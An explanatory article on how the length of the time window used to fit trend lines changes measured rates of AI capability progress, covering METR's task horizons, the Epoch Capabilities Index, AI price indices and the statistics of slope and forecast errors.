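# Time Windows for Measuring Progress in Machine Learning Capabilities

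## What is being measured, and what is a measurement window?

In machine learning, programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. To track progress, researchers give each new model (a trained program, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) a set of standard tests, plot the results against the models' release dates and fit a line. The slope of the line is the rate of progress. A measurement window is the range of release dates included in the fit. Its length matters because a line fitted to seven years of models can have quite a different slope from one fitted to only the last two years, even when both end at the same model.

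In January 2026, METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, published growth rates for a single measure of ability over three windows, which opened in 2019, 2023 and 2024 and all closed in late 2025 (METR, 2026). The measure doubled every 196 days over the longest window, every 131 days over the middle one and every 89 days over the shortest.

The look-ahead is how far into the future someone extends the fitted line, and it is a separate choice. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They fitted a line to six years of models and extended it to the point where a model could do software tasks that take a person a month. Their central estimate for that point was mid-2029, so the look-ahead was about four years.

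METR calls its measure "time horizon", which is easy to confuse with both of these spans. "Task horizon" is a safer name, because the measure is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means the working time a skilled human needs for the task, not calendar time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, had a task horizon of 60 minutes in METR's January table.

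### What goes on the vertical axis

The simplest series is the score on one benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. A benchmark can separate models only within a limited range of ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, explains that it can't distinguish a bad model from a terrible one when both score 0%, or a good model from an excellent one when both score 100%. A benchmark is saturated once the best models crowd together at the top, which according to Epoch AI tends to happen within one to three years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each limit. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would score zero on the hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath, while o1 and o3, two much later OpenAI models of different strength, would probably both ace an older test called WinoGrande.

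Because of the S-shape, scores on a single benchmark will rise slowly, then quickly, then level off, even if models improve at a steady rate. Anyone who measures over a short window during the fast phase will attribute to the models a speed that comes from the test.

A combined index avoids this problem by pooling many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one score, which Epoch AI estimates statistically from overlapping results on dozens of benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch fixed the arbitrary scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and warns that a score means nothing by itself. In theory, though, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, so a steeper line means faster progress. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, which the web notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe as using a mix of internal and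 external benchmarks.

The task horizon instead measures tasks by how long they take people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary average. The tasks in the original paper take people from one second to 30 hours. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes 3 seconds, writing a program that converts data files takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading simulator takes 8 hours. Some lengths are experts' estimates rather than measured times. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that 29% of the 228 tasks in the current suite rely on such estimates, and that METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours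 or more.

METR then runs the model several times on every task, and an automatic scorer marks each run as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. To describe the decline, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p = σ(0) = 0.5, so h is the 50% task horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, a model with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.86 has an 80% chance of success on a 12-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a five-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is about the ratio Kwa and colleagues found in real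 models.

A model can consistently complete some tasks at its 50% horizon and consistently fail others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also doesn't measure how long a model can work unattended, because models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A thousand one-hour problems in a row count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could split them up.

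The time horizon also depends on the kind of work measured. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. Even within software, METR likens its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer with little background on the project, who is slower than someone who knows it well.

### From a slope to a yearly factor

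GPT-2 had a task horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes, about 3,300 times as long. On an ordinary scale, the early models would all lie along the bottom of the chart. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so going from 1 minute to 2 minutes covers the same distance as going from 1 hour to 2 hours. Anything that doubles at regular intervals therefore appears as a straight line.

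The slope of that line can be expressed as a doubling time or a yearly growth factor. A quantity that doubles every d days doubles 365/d times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^(365/d). Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for the years 2019 to 2025, which is 1.76 doublings a year, or a yearly factor of 3.4. Conversely, a yearly factor F gives a doubling time of 365/log₂(F) days, so tenfold growth a year means a doubling every 110 days. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so shortening it from six months to three raises yearly growth from fourfold to sixteenfold.

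The exponential growth, which appears as a straight line on a log scale, is a finding rather than a product of the method, because release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. METR also tried a straight line on the ordinary scale and a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date) on the models released up to March 2025, and both fitted much worse.

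How much progress a step on the log scale represents is less settled. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how hard tasks of each length are for AI systems, difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and climbed steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

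An index such as the ECI needs no logarithm, because its points already behave somewhat like doublings. When the index launched, Epoch AI estimated that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the task horizon. At that rate, a slope of 15 points a year would mean three doublings a year, or an eightfold increase in the task horizon. Such conversions are rough. Ho and colleagues, who built the method behind the ECI, convert their own yearly gain to a doubling time of "around 5 months" in the main text and about 4 months in the footnote that shows the arithmetic.

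Most of these lines run through only the frontier, which is the best score any model had reached by a given date. A later model that scores lower doesn't change the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 appeared in February 2025, two months after the full release of o1, but added no point because it scored 2.09 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, against 2.28 for o1. The frontier therefore moves in steps. It also includes only models that somebody tested. METR warns that its list isn't a complete record of the most capable models, and some notable releases of 2026 never got a task horizon.

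### What pushes the line up

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute lets developers train larger models on more data. In a 2018 analysis that Kwa and colleagues cite, Amodei and Hernandez found that the compute used in AI training had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012. But chips and electricity cost money, and Kwa and colleagues list compute among the factors that could slow the trend.

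After training, a model still uses compute every time it runs. Many recent models can use more of it on a hard problem by writing out long intermediate work before they answer, and developers offer settings that control how much. That is why the table of Ho and colleagues has entries such as "Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64K thinking)", where 64K is a budget of about 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Each score is for a model run with a particular budget, so part of a rise in scores can come from bigger budgets.

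Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. It improves when researchers find better designs, training methods or data. Epoch AI combined the trend in capabilities with figures on training compute and estimated that the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of about six each year. The capability chart alone can't separate efficiency gains from extra spending, since both raise the score.

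Reinforcement learning on reasoning is a newer stage of training. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI's o1, first shown in September 2024, made the approach widely known. A new method like this can cause a level shift, which is a one-off jump after which progress continues at the old slope, or it can make the slope steeper. Epoch AI allows for both by fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. The distinction matters for forecasts because the gains from a steeper slope keep growing over time.

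### Three questions, three windows

Someone who asks how fast AI is advancing may want to know how fast it is improving now, whether the pace has changed, or where the trend leads. People often treat these as one question, but a window that suits one can be useless for another.

The natural window for estimating the present pace is the most recent period with enough models to fit a line. If the trend has changed, including older points biases the estimate towards the earlier pace. But the newest points are the hardest to measure. METR calls task horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and when Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed its chart in October 2026, the last model added was Claude Mythos Preview, in May. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, another METR publication, that the abilities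 relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

Detecting a change of pace requires data from both sides of a suspected breakpoint, the date at which the slope of the fitted trend changes. The window therefore has to extend beyond the recent period, however well that period is measured. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared the company's pace in October 2026 with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, according to the news site Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The result is a ratio, so it depends as much on the earlier pace as on the later one. Infobae also reports that METR acknowledged that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case an ordinary pace afterwards would look like a speed-up.

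Where the trend leads depends on its slope and how long it lasts. Going from o3's 110 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes about 6.5 doublings. At 207 days each, these take 3.7 years and end in late 2028, and any error in the doubling time is multiplied by 6.5. Kwa and colleagues arrived at mid-2029 because they started from the fitted line, and o3 lay above it. When they used only the models of 2024 and 2025, half of the probability fell in 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in this result because that window contained just seven frontier models.

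A forecast adds a risk that no choice of window removes, because the causes of the trend may change. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, separates the measured trend from the forecast. It fits one line to task horizons since 2019 and another to those since 2023, extends both to tasks that take a working year, and calls the resulting dates "an extrapolation", valid only if the fitted trend continues. It also fits a line to the earlier models alone and checks it against later ones. This tests how well the earlier trend held up, but the paper acknowledges that it can't validate the forecast.

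*Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objects that many people took the projection by Kwa and colleagues to mean that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years. The projection was about tidy software tasks with clear success criteria, and progress on other kinds of work may be slower.

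## How much does the measured pace depend on the window?

Moving the start of the window from 2019 to 2024 more than doubles the measured pace of METR's task horizon. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before. In one study of AI prices, changing the window turns a rise into a fall.

### METR's task horizon

The three doubling times that METR published in January 2026 come from a new set of 228 tasks. METR also calculated doubling times for the same three windows using results on the older set of 170 tasks.

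| Window opens | Doubling time, new tasks | Doubling time, old tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 195.8 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 165.3 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 108.9 days | 17-fold |

All three windows end with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and which had a task horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks. The windows differ only in how far back they start, so the differences in measured pace must come from the earlier models.

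The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, doubling about every 220 days. Over the next 14 months it grew by only half a doubling, to about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024. It then doubled six times in the 560 days between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, or once every 93 days. A window that starts in 2024 covers only this fast stretch. One that starts in 2023 also includes the 14 slow months, and one that starts in 2019 adds four years at an intermediate pace.

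Each of these figures compares only two models, so they are rougher than METR's fitted lines. The slow stretch is especially uncertain because METR's ranges for GPT-4 (1.6 to 6.9 minutes) and GPT-4o (3 to 10 minutes) overlap.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured pace. On the new tasks, the horizon of the original GPT-4 fell by 35% and that of its November 2023 version by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower early horizons and higher later ones made the trend steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 over the same dates. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, but that fit combines both sets of tasks because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

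The choice of benchmark can change the measured pace even more. For 2024 models, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days on their own tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from public software projects. They suspect that the estimates of how long humans take on the easiest SWE-bench problems are too low, which would understate the time horizons of weaker models and make growth look too fast.

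Kwa and colleagues also suggested that the pace might have increased in 2024. OpenAI's o3 was well above their long-run trend line, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 0.6% of the time if the old trend still held. But when they excluded the shortest tasks and fitted only models from 2023 to 2025, growth was just 20% faster than over the full period, and they judged the two trends consistent.

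*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, calls the early suggestion "pretty speculative" because it was based on six data points. Data from later models supported it. By the end of 2025, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 days on the new ones.

The commentary gives the recent pace as tenfold growth a year, based on a doubling every 3.5 months. That is midway between four months for the models of 2024 and 2025 together and three months for those of 2025 alone. But METR's own figure for the window from 2024 is 88.6 days, or just under three months, which means 17-fold growth. The difference of a few weeks in doubling time raises the yearly factor by more than half.

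Adding the models of early 2026 changed the doubling times for the two longer windows little. Poleg, whose site *Old/New* charts METR's results file, gives METR's fitted doubling time as about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023, using data through April 2026. The January figures also predate METR's March 2026 correction of a mistake in its regularization, a setting that limits how closely a fitted curve follows the data.

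### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the frontier of the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Using data from September 1, 2026, it now puts the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the models of 2026 barely changed the estimate of the recent pace.

The slower pace used for comparison fell from 8 points a year to 6 in the newer analysis, which sorts models by type instead of splitting them at a date. The slow line covers 10 non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the fast line covers 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The newer analysis also leaves out models from before 2023, which Epoch AI's two previous analyses had included. Because the slow pace fell, the fast pace is now 2.3 times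 the slow one, up from 1.9 times in the earlier analysis, even though the fast pace also fell slightly.

The measured rate varies much more over much shorter windows. The frontier rose by 3.2 points from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5 Pro in October, a rate of 7 points a year. It rose by 11.4 points from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, a rate of 21 points a year. Over the two periods together, the rate was 14 points a year, the same as the longer trend.

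After that, the frontier almost stopped rising. Between late April and mid-August 2026, Claude Fable 5 was the only model in Epoch AI's data to beat GPT-5.5 Pro, by 0.8 points. Someone who looked only at the previous six months could have announced a slowdown in October 2025 and a dramatic speed-up in April 2026. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for most of these frontier models are three to six points wide, about as much as the frontier gains in three to five months.

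### The price of a completed task

AI companies usually charge by the token. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected posted prices from 86 providers to measure how fast the price of AI of a given quality is falling. Zhu tracks both the price per token and the price per completed task, which is the token price multiplied by the number of tokens a model uses on a benchmark task. The price per task can rise while the price per token falls, because reasoning models use many more tokens.

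To hold quality constant, Zhu fits this equation:

log p = α + β × θ + δₜ

Here p is the price, θ is a capability score estimated from benchmarks, and β is the extra price that goes with more capability. Each month t has its own term δₜ, and the change in δ from one month to the next is the price change at constant capability. Zhu fits the equation to a window with a fixed number of months, keeps the newest monthly change, moves the window forward one month and repeats. Chaining these changes together gives a price index.

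In this study, "window" therefore means the number of months in each fit, not the measurement window. The two are connected because a longer fit needs more months of data before the index can begin.

With a seven-month fit, the price per token fell by 0.51 log points a year, or about 40%. Zhu's central estimate for the price per task was a rise of 0.47 log points a year, or about 60%, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of about a third to a fourfold rise. With a 13-month fit, the price per task fell faster than the price per token.

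Zhu doesn't treat the 13-month result as evidence, because it rests on only five monthly changes and the study's rule requires twelve. The seven-month result is too imprecise to establish whether the price per task was rising or falling. Together, they still illustrate how the choice of window can reverse a result.

Both results can come from one series because they cover different months. Zhu had 17 months of price-per-task data, from April 2025 to August 2026. The index from the seven-month fit runs from September 2025 to August 2026. The 13-month fit needs most of the data to produce its first change, so its index runs only from March to August 2026.

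Suppose, with invented numbers, that the price per task was 100 in September 2025, 120 in March 2026 and 110 in August. The price rose by 10% from September but fell by 8% from March. Here the longer fit produces the shorter measurement window. That window also has only five monthly changes, so Zhu has to multiply their sum by 12/5 to scale it to a full year, which multiplies any error in the sum by the same factor.

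The length of the fit also affects β. Across successive 13-month fits, β dropped from 0.79 to 0.45, so the extra price for a more capable model shrank. A 25-month fit cannot show this change because it uses a single β for the whole period. The value of β determines how much of each price the equation assigns to capability and how much it leaves for the monthly terms. The measured fall in the price per token, for which Zhu has 31 months of data, also depends on the window. It was 0.51 log points a year with the seven-month fit and 0.73, or about 52%, with the 13-month fit.

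### From a 12-hour task to a month of work

The window matters most when someone extends the line into the future. If a quantity doubles every D days, the time it takes to grow from h to a target H is:

time = D × log₂(H / h)

One work-month, or 167 hours, is 13.9 times as long as a 12-hour task horizon, so a model horizon of 12 hours has to double 3.8 times to reach it. At 88.6 days per doubling, that takes about 11 months; at 130.8 days, about 16 months; and at 196.5 days, about two years. All three estimates assume the same starting model, the same target and unbroken exponential growth, so the 13-month difference between the shortest and the longest comes entirely from the window.

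An error in the starting level changes the forecast much less than the choice of pace does. If the model's true horizon were 6 hours instead of 12, the forecast would need one more doubling, which adds three months at the fast pace or six and a half at the slow one. The true horizon would have to be about half an hour, 25 times shorter than 12 hours, to delay the fast forecast as much as switching to the slow pace would.

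The gap between the dates given by the fast and slow paces grows with the distance to the target, because D multiplies that whole distance in the formula. A working year of about 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away, which puts the two dates 26 months apart, twice the gap for a work-month. Mistaking 6 hours for 12 still shifts the date by exactly one doubling time, because an error in h only changes where the count begins.

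The slope is the better measured of the two, at least within a given window. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any particular model's horizon, because errors in the horizons tend to go in the same direction. If their tasks happen to be easy for AI systems, every model's horizon is too long, and the whole line moves up but its slope stays the same. Their 95% interval for the doubling time is 166 to 240 days, so the 3.8 doublings above would take 21 to 30 months.

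Even the early end of that range is ten months later than the forecast from the 2024 window. The interval covers how the slope might vary with other tasks and other attempts at them, assuming that one trend has held since 2019. It doesn't measure how wrong the forecast would be if that assumption failed. A reader who sees a margin of about 19% may think the doubling time is known to within 19%, but a later starting date would cut the estimate by more than half.

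### Noise or a change of pace?

Two windows can give different estimates of the pace because the measurements are noisy or because the pace changed. If the pace is constant and the scores scatter around the trend line, a longer window is better because more of the scatter cancels out. If the pace has changed, a shorter window is better for estimating the current pace, because a longer one blends the old pace with the new.

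If a task horizon doubles every 200 days for four years and then every 100 days for two, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced models from all six years gives a doubling time of about 160 days, which matches the pace in neither period. Testing more models from the same six years would make that estimate more precise, but would not bring it closer to the recent pace of 100 days.

If noise were the only cause, moving the start of the window forward should sometimes raise the measured pace and sometimes lower it. The pace in METR's data rises each time, on both sets of tasks. The ECI, which pools dozens of benchmarks, also speeds up in 2024. In an April 2026 study that tested for breaks in the trend, Epoch AI reported an acceleration in the ECI and some other measures after reasoning models appeared. These results favour a real change of pace over noise.

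METR's three figures are weaker evidence than they look because the windows overlap. Every model in the 2024 window is also in the other two. If METR had overestimated the latest models, all three lines would be too steep, especially the shortest. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* raised this possibility after METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. On the chart of 80% task horizons, one commenter saw stagnation after GPT-4, then rapid improvement, then a return to the earlier slope after o3. The 50% chart showed no such clear slowdown. Another commenter reported that some METR staff also thought measurement noise had raised recent 50% horizons.

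A real change of pace may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* works through a case in which the horizon doubles every 3.5 months for two years and then goes back to doubling every seven. At the end of the fast period, the horizon is about ten times longer than it would otherwise have been, a lead of roughly two years that remains after the pace slows. A forecaster who measured only the fast period would start from the right level but overestimate the later pace, and the error would grow the further ahead they looked.

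The half-year swings in the ECI look more like noise. The slope went from 7 points a year to 21 and then to almost zero, but all 13 frontier models stayed within about two points of a single straight line. The swings could still hide a lasting change in late 2025, because a modest change in slope takes time to move the frontier more than two points from the old line.

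## How precisely can a short window fix a rate of progress?

Noise can change the slope of a fitted line even when the true rate of progress is constant. The size of this change depends on how large the errors are, how many models the window contains and how far apart in time the models are. In a six-month window, noise can account for most of the fitted slope.

### Independent errors

Suppose n models appear at even intervals over T years. Each score equals the true trend plus a random error with standard deviation s, and the errors are independent, so an overestimate for one model has no bearing on the next. The usual fitted line minimises the squared distances to the points. Its slope is

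b = Σ(t − t̄)y / Σ(t − t̄)²

where y is a model's score, t its release date and t̄ the average date. The models at the two ends of the window have the most influence, because they are furthest from t̄. Since each y has an independent error of size s, the standard error of the slope, which is the typical gap between the measured and the true slope, is

SE = s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

With even gaps of T/(n − 1) years, the sum works out to T²n(n + 1) / (12(n − 1)), so

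SE = s / √(T²n(n + 1) / (12(n − 1)))

For example, if four models are evenly spaced over six months, two lie 3 months from the midpoint and two lie 1 month from it. The squared distances add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20 square months, or 0.139 square years, whose square root is 0.373 years. If s is 2 index points, the standard error is 2/0.373, or 5.4 points a year.

The table uses illustrative inputs: errors of 2 points, eight releases a year and a true slope of 15 points a year. These are fairly close to the figures for the Epoch Capabilities Index, where 13 models set new records in 21 months.

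| Window | Releases | Standard error (points a year) | Where 95% of measured slopes fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 5.4 | 4.5 to 25.5 |
| 12 months | 8 | 2.2 | 10.8 to 19.2 |
| 24 months | 16 | 0.8 | 13.4 to 16.6 |

Over six months, noise alone can make a steady pace look like a near standstill or a sharp acceleration. Comparing two successive half-years is even harder because each slope has a standard error of 5.4 points a year, which makes the standard error of their difference 5.4 × √2, or 7.6 points a year.

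At a steady release rate, doubling the window reduces the error by a factor of about 2.8. The models are spread over twice as much time, which halves the error, and there are twice as many of them, which divides it by a further √2. The error therefore shrinks roughly as the window length T to the power −1.5. More frequent releases help much less than a longer window. A six-month window would need about 39 models to match the precision of eight models over a year.

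These ranges also assume that the size of the noise is known. Someone who has only the four models must estimate it from their scatter around the fitted line, which leaves only two degrees of freedom. The 95% margin then grows from about 2 standard errors to 4.3, or 23 points a year on either side, so four models can't establish that a true slope of 15 points a year is above zero.

A longer window gives a much more precise estimate of the rate. The 13 record-setting models in Epoch AI's data scatter around their fitted line by about 1.2 points. If those deviations are independent, the slope of 14 points a year has a standard error of about 0.6 points a year.

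### Shocks that last

A mistake in testing one model affects one point on the chart. A better training method raises the score of the model that introduces it and of the models that come after, because developers keep what works and competitors copy it. Progress with lasting shocks is a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the average gain per step and nₜ is a random shock. The series has no tendency to return to its earlier trend after a shock, so every later score includes that shock.

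The natural estimate of the drift is the total gain divided by the length of the window, so it uses only the first and last scores. If the combined shocks have a standard deviation of K over one year, they have a standard deviation of K√T over T years. Dividing by T gives the estimate a standard error of K/√T.

To compare this with the earlier case, suppose each of eight releases a year brings a lasting shock of 2 points. K is then 2 × √8, or 5.7 points, and the true slope is still 15.

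| Window | Standard error, independent errors | Standard error, lasting shocks | Where 95% of slopes fall, lasting shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.4 | 8.0 | −0.7 to 30.7 |
| 12 months | 2.2 | 5.7 | 3.9 to 26.1 |
| 24 months | 0.8 | 4.0 | 7.2 to 22.8 |

Over a six-month window, the standard error of the estimated rate is large, and similar whether errors are independent or shocks last. Over two years, it is five times as large if shocks last. Reducing it to 2 points a year takes a window of just over a year if errors are independent, and eight years if shocks last.

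Neither assumption fits model releases by itself. Scores behave like noisy measurements of an underlying level that itself changes randomly, because real advances last while the luck of a particular test run mostly doesn't. In a window of a few months, the measurement noise is usually the bigger problem. Over several years it averages out, but the lasting shocks remain. The independent-error figures are therefore best read as a minimum, and they are probably far too optimistic for windows of two years or more.

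The 13 ECI scores are too few to show how much of the scatter comes from lasting shocks and how much from independent noise. Each record-setting model's distance from the line is almost uncorrelated with the next one's, which looks like independent noise. But five of the six records from June 2025 to early February 2026 were below the line, and the next three were all above it. If all the scatter came from lasting shocks, the scores would imply a K of about 4.6 points and a slope error of about 3.5 points a year, six times the earlier figure.

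### Forecasting costs that are already known

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the random walk on technologies whose later history is known. They gathered unit costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, acrylic fibre and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. Many of the series covered only 15 or 20 years.

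For each technology, they started from every possible year, took the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost over the previous five years, and projected it up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts that they could compare with actual costs.

If the window contains m yearly changes and the look-ahead is τ years, the forecast error has two sources:

error = τ × (μ − estimated μ) + the sum of the shocks in the next τ years

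The future shocks are independent in the simplest version, so their variances add up to K²τ. The estimated drift has a variance of K²/m, by the same reasoning as before. Multiplying an error by τ multiplies its variance by τ², so the slope contributes K²τ²/m. Together:

variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when the look-ahead is as long as the window (τ = m). For longer look-aheads, the slope error is larger because the same mistake is repeated every year. Its effect grows in proportion to time, while future shocks partly cancel and their total grows only with the square root of time. The slope's share of the variance is τ/(m + τ), which is half for a two-year look-ahead from a two-year window and 80% for the same look-ahead from a six-month window.

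With the illustrative K of 5.7 points, the index should gain 30 points in two years. The typical error of that forecast is 18 points with a six-month window, 14 with a one-year window and 11 with a two-year window. It would still be 8 points if the forecaster knew the slope exactly, because future shocks can't be predicted from past data.

Forecast errors in the historical data grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that successive shocks were correlated, so that an unusually good year tended to precede another good one. Some of this correlation may be an artefact of averaging costs over each year. Either way, correlation of the strength they fitted raises the slope error from a five-year window by about 30%.

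Their errors also fell as they lengthened the window from 4 yearly changes to 16, roughly as the formula predicts for a constant drift. For these technologies, the longest window they tested was therefore the best. If the underlying rates had changed often, adding older data would eventually have increased the errors.

Even a long record can leave the rate of progress uncertain. Solar modules fell in cost by about 10% a year, with yearly shocks of about 15%. Five years of changes give a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, two-thirds of the rate itself, while 33 years give 2.6 points. One study's forecast, based on all 33 years, still gave a chance of about 5% that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so their rates weren't proportionally easier to estimate.

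The size of these errors doesn't carry over to AI, because benchmark scores arrive at irregular intervals, while the costs were recorded once a year. Slope errors still multiply in the same way, however. Ho and colleagues estimated frontier progress at 0.55 units a year on their own capability scale, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Looking three years ahead, they projected a task horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

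The slope error accounts for almost all of that range. The interval for the slope is 0.22 units a year wide, which becomes 0.66 units after three years. Their conversion turns 0.66 units into an 11-fold difference in task horizon, so an uncertainty of about 20% in the rate produces a range from about 2.6 to 30 weeks.

### Records and clusters

The formulas treat each model's score as an independent draw around the trend. But a frontier is a running maximum, so it over-represents models whose scores came out too high. An overrated model can also keep a slightly better successor off the frontier.

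In July 2026, Epoch AI scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1 and Claude Opus 5 at 161.6, just below the record of 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had set in June. The 90% intervals for all three scores are five to seven points wide, so July could have brought no new records, one or two, but of the three models, the fitted line includes only Claude Fable 5.

Using the highest score to measure the frontier biases its level upward. A constant bias doesn't affect the slope, but the bias grows as more models compete near the top. Suppose two models compete at the start of a year and eight at the end, all equally good, and each score has an independent error of 2 points. On average, the best of two scores is 1.1 points too high and the best of eight is 2.8 points too high, so the measured frontier rises 1.7 points even though no model has improved. If the true slope is 15 points a year, that is an error of 11%,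 and more releases by the end of the year would increase it.

A running maximum also can't fall. Its slope is zero in any window without a new record, though developers may have made progress that didn't raise the top score. After an overestimated record, progress can seem to stall for several months until a later model beats the inflated score. Epoch AI and Ho and colleagues fit a line through record-setting models only, which keeps those flat months from counting as extra data points but still selects for lucky scores.

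Releases also come in clusters. Among the 13 records in Epoch AI's data, Gemini 2.5 Pro came 104 days after o1, but o3 followed only 16 days later. The general formula with Σ(t − t̄)² still works for uneven dates, but models released close together add little information about the slope. The difference between two models released on the same day, for example, can't be used to measure the rate of progress.

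Related models may also share errors. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day, and three versions of GPT-5.6 on another. If a benchmark suits one model in such a group, it probably suits the others too. Suppose the eight releases in the one-year example came as four evenly spaced pairs, with identical errors within each pair. They would count as four models, and the standard error would rise from 2.2 to 2.7 points a year.

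### One set of tasks for every model

The largest uncertainty in the task horizon comes from the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. The upper end is 4.3 times the lower end, or 2.1 doublings. At METR's recent pace of 89 days per doubling, that is about six months of progress. The progress expected over a six-month window is therefore about as large as the uncertainty in the last model's horizon.

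The interval had been wider on the older set of tasks, where it ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, or 3.5 doublings. In *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, METR attributed the high upper end to a shortage of long tasks and said that a horizon above 20 hours would be surprising. METR later increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which brought the upper end down from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

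Running the models more often on the same tasks would improve precision much less than adding tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a model either passed every attempt at a task or failed every one, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. A repeat run therefore usually gives the same result as the previous run.

METR obtains its intervals by resampling. It repeatedly draws a random selection of task families, tasks and runs from its data, recalculates the horizon each time, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.54 doublings. If this were used as s in the slope formula, the standard error for four models over six months would be 1.4 doublings a year, and a true doubling time of 89 days could appear as anything from about 53 to 280 days.

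That calculation treats the errors as independent, but the models all take the same test and can therefore share errors. Errors that raise every horizon by the same factor don't affect the slope, so the intervals for individual models can considerably overstate the uncertainty about the pace.

METR's intervals for the doubling time itself account for this better. On the new tasks, the doubling time since 2023 has a 95% interval from 107 to 161 days, or growth of between about 11-fold and fivefold a year. METR gives no interval for the 89-day doubling time since 2024. Other task-horizon studies have found even wider ranges. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures what models can do without first writing out their reasoning, found a doubling time of 319 days in one robustness check, with an interval from 155 to 612 days.

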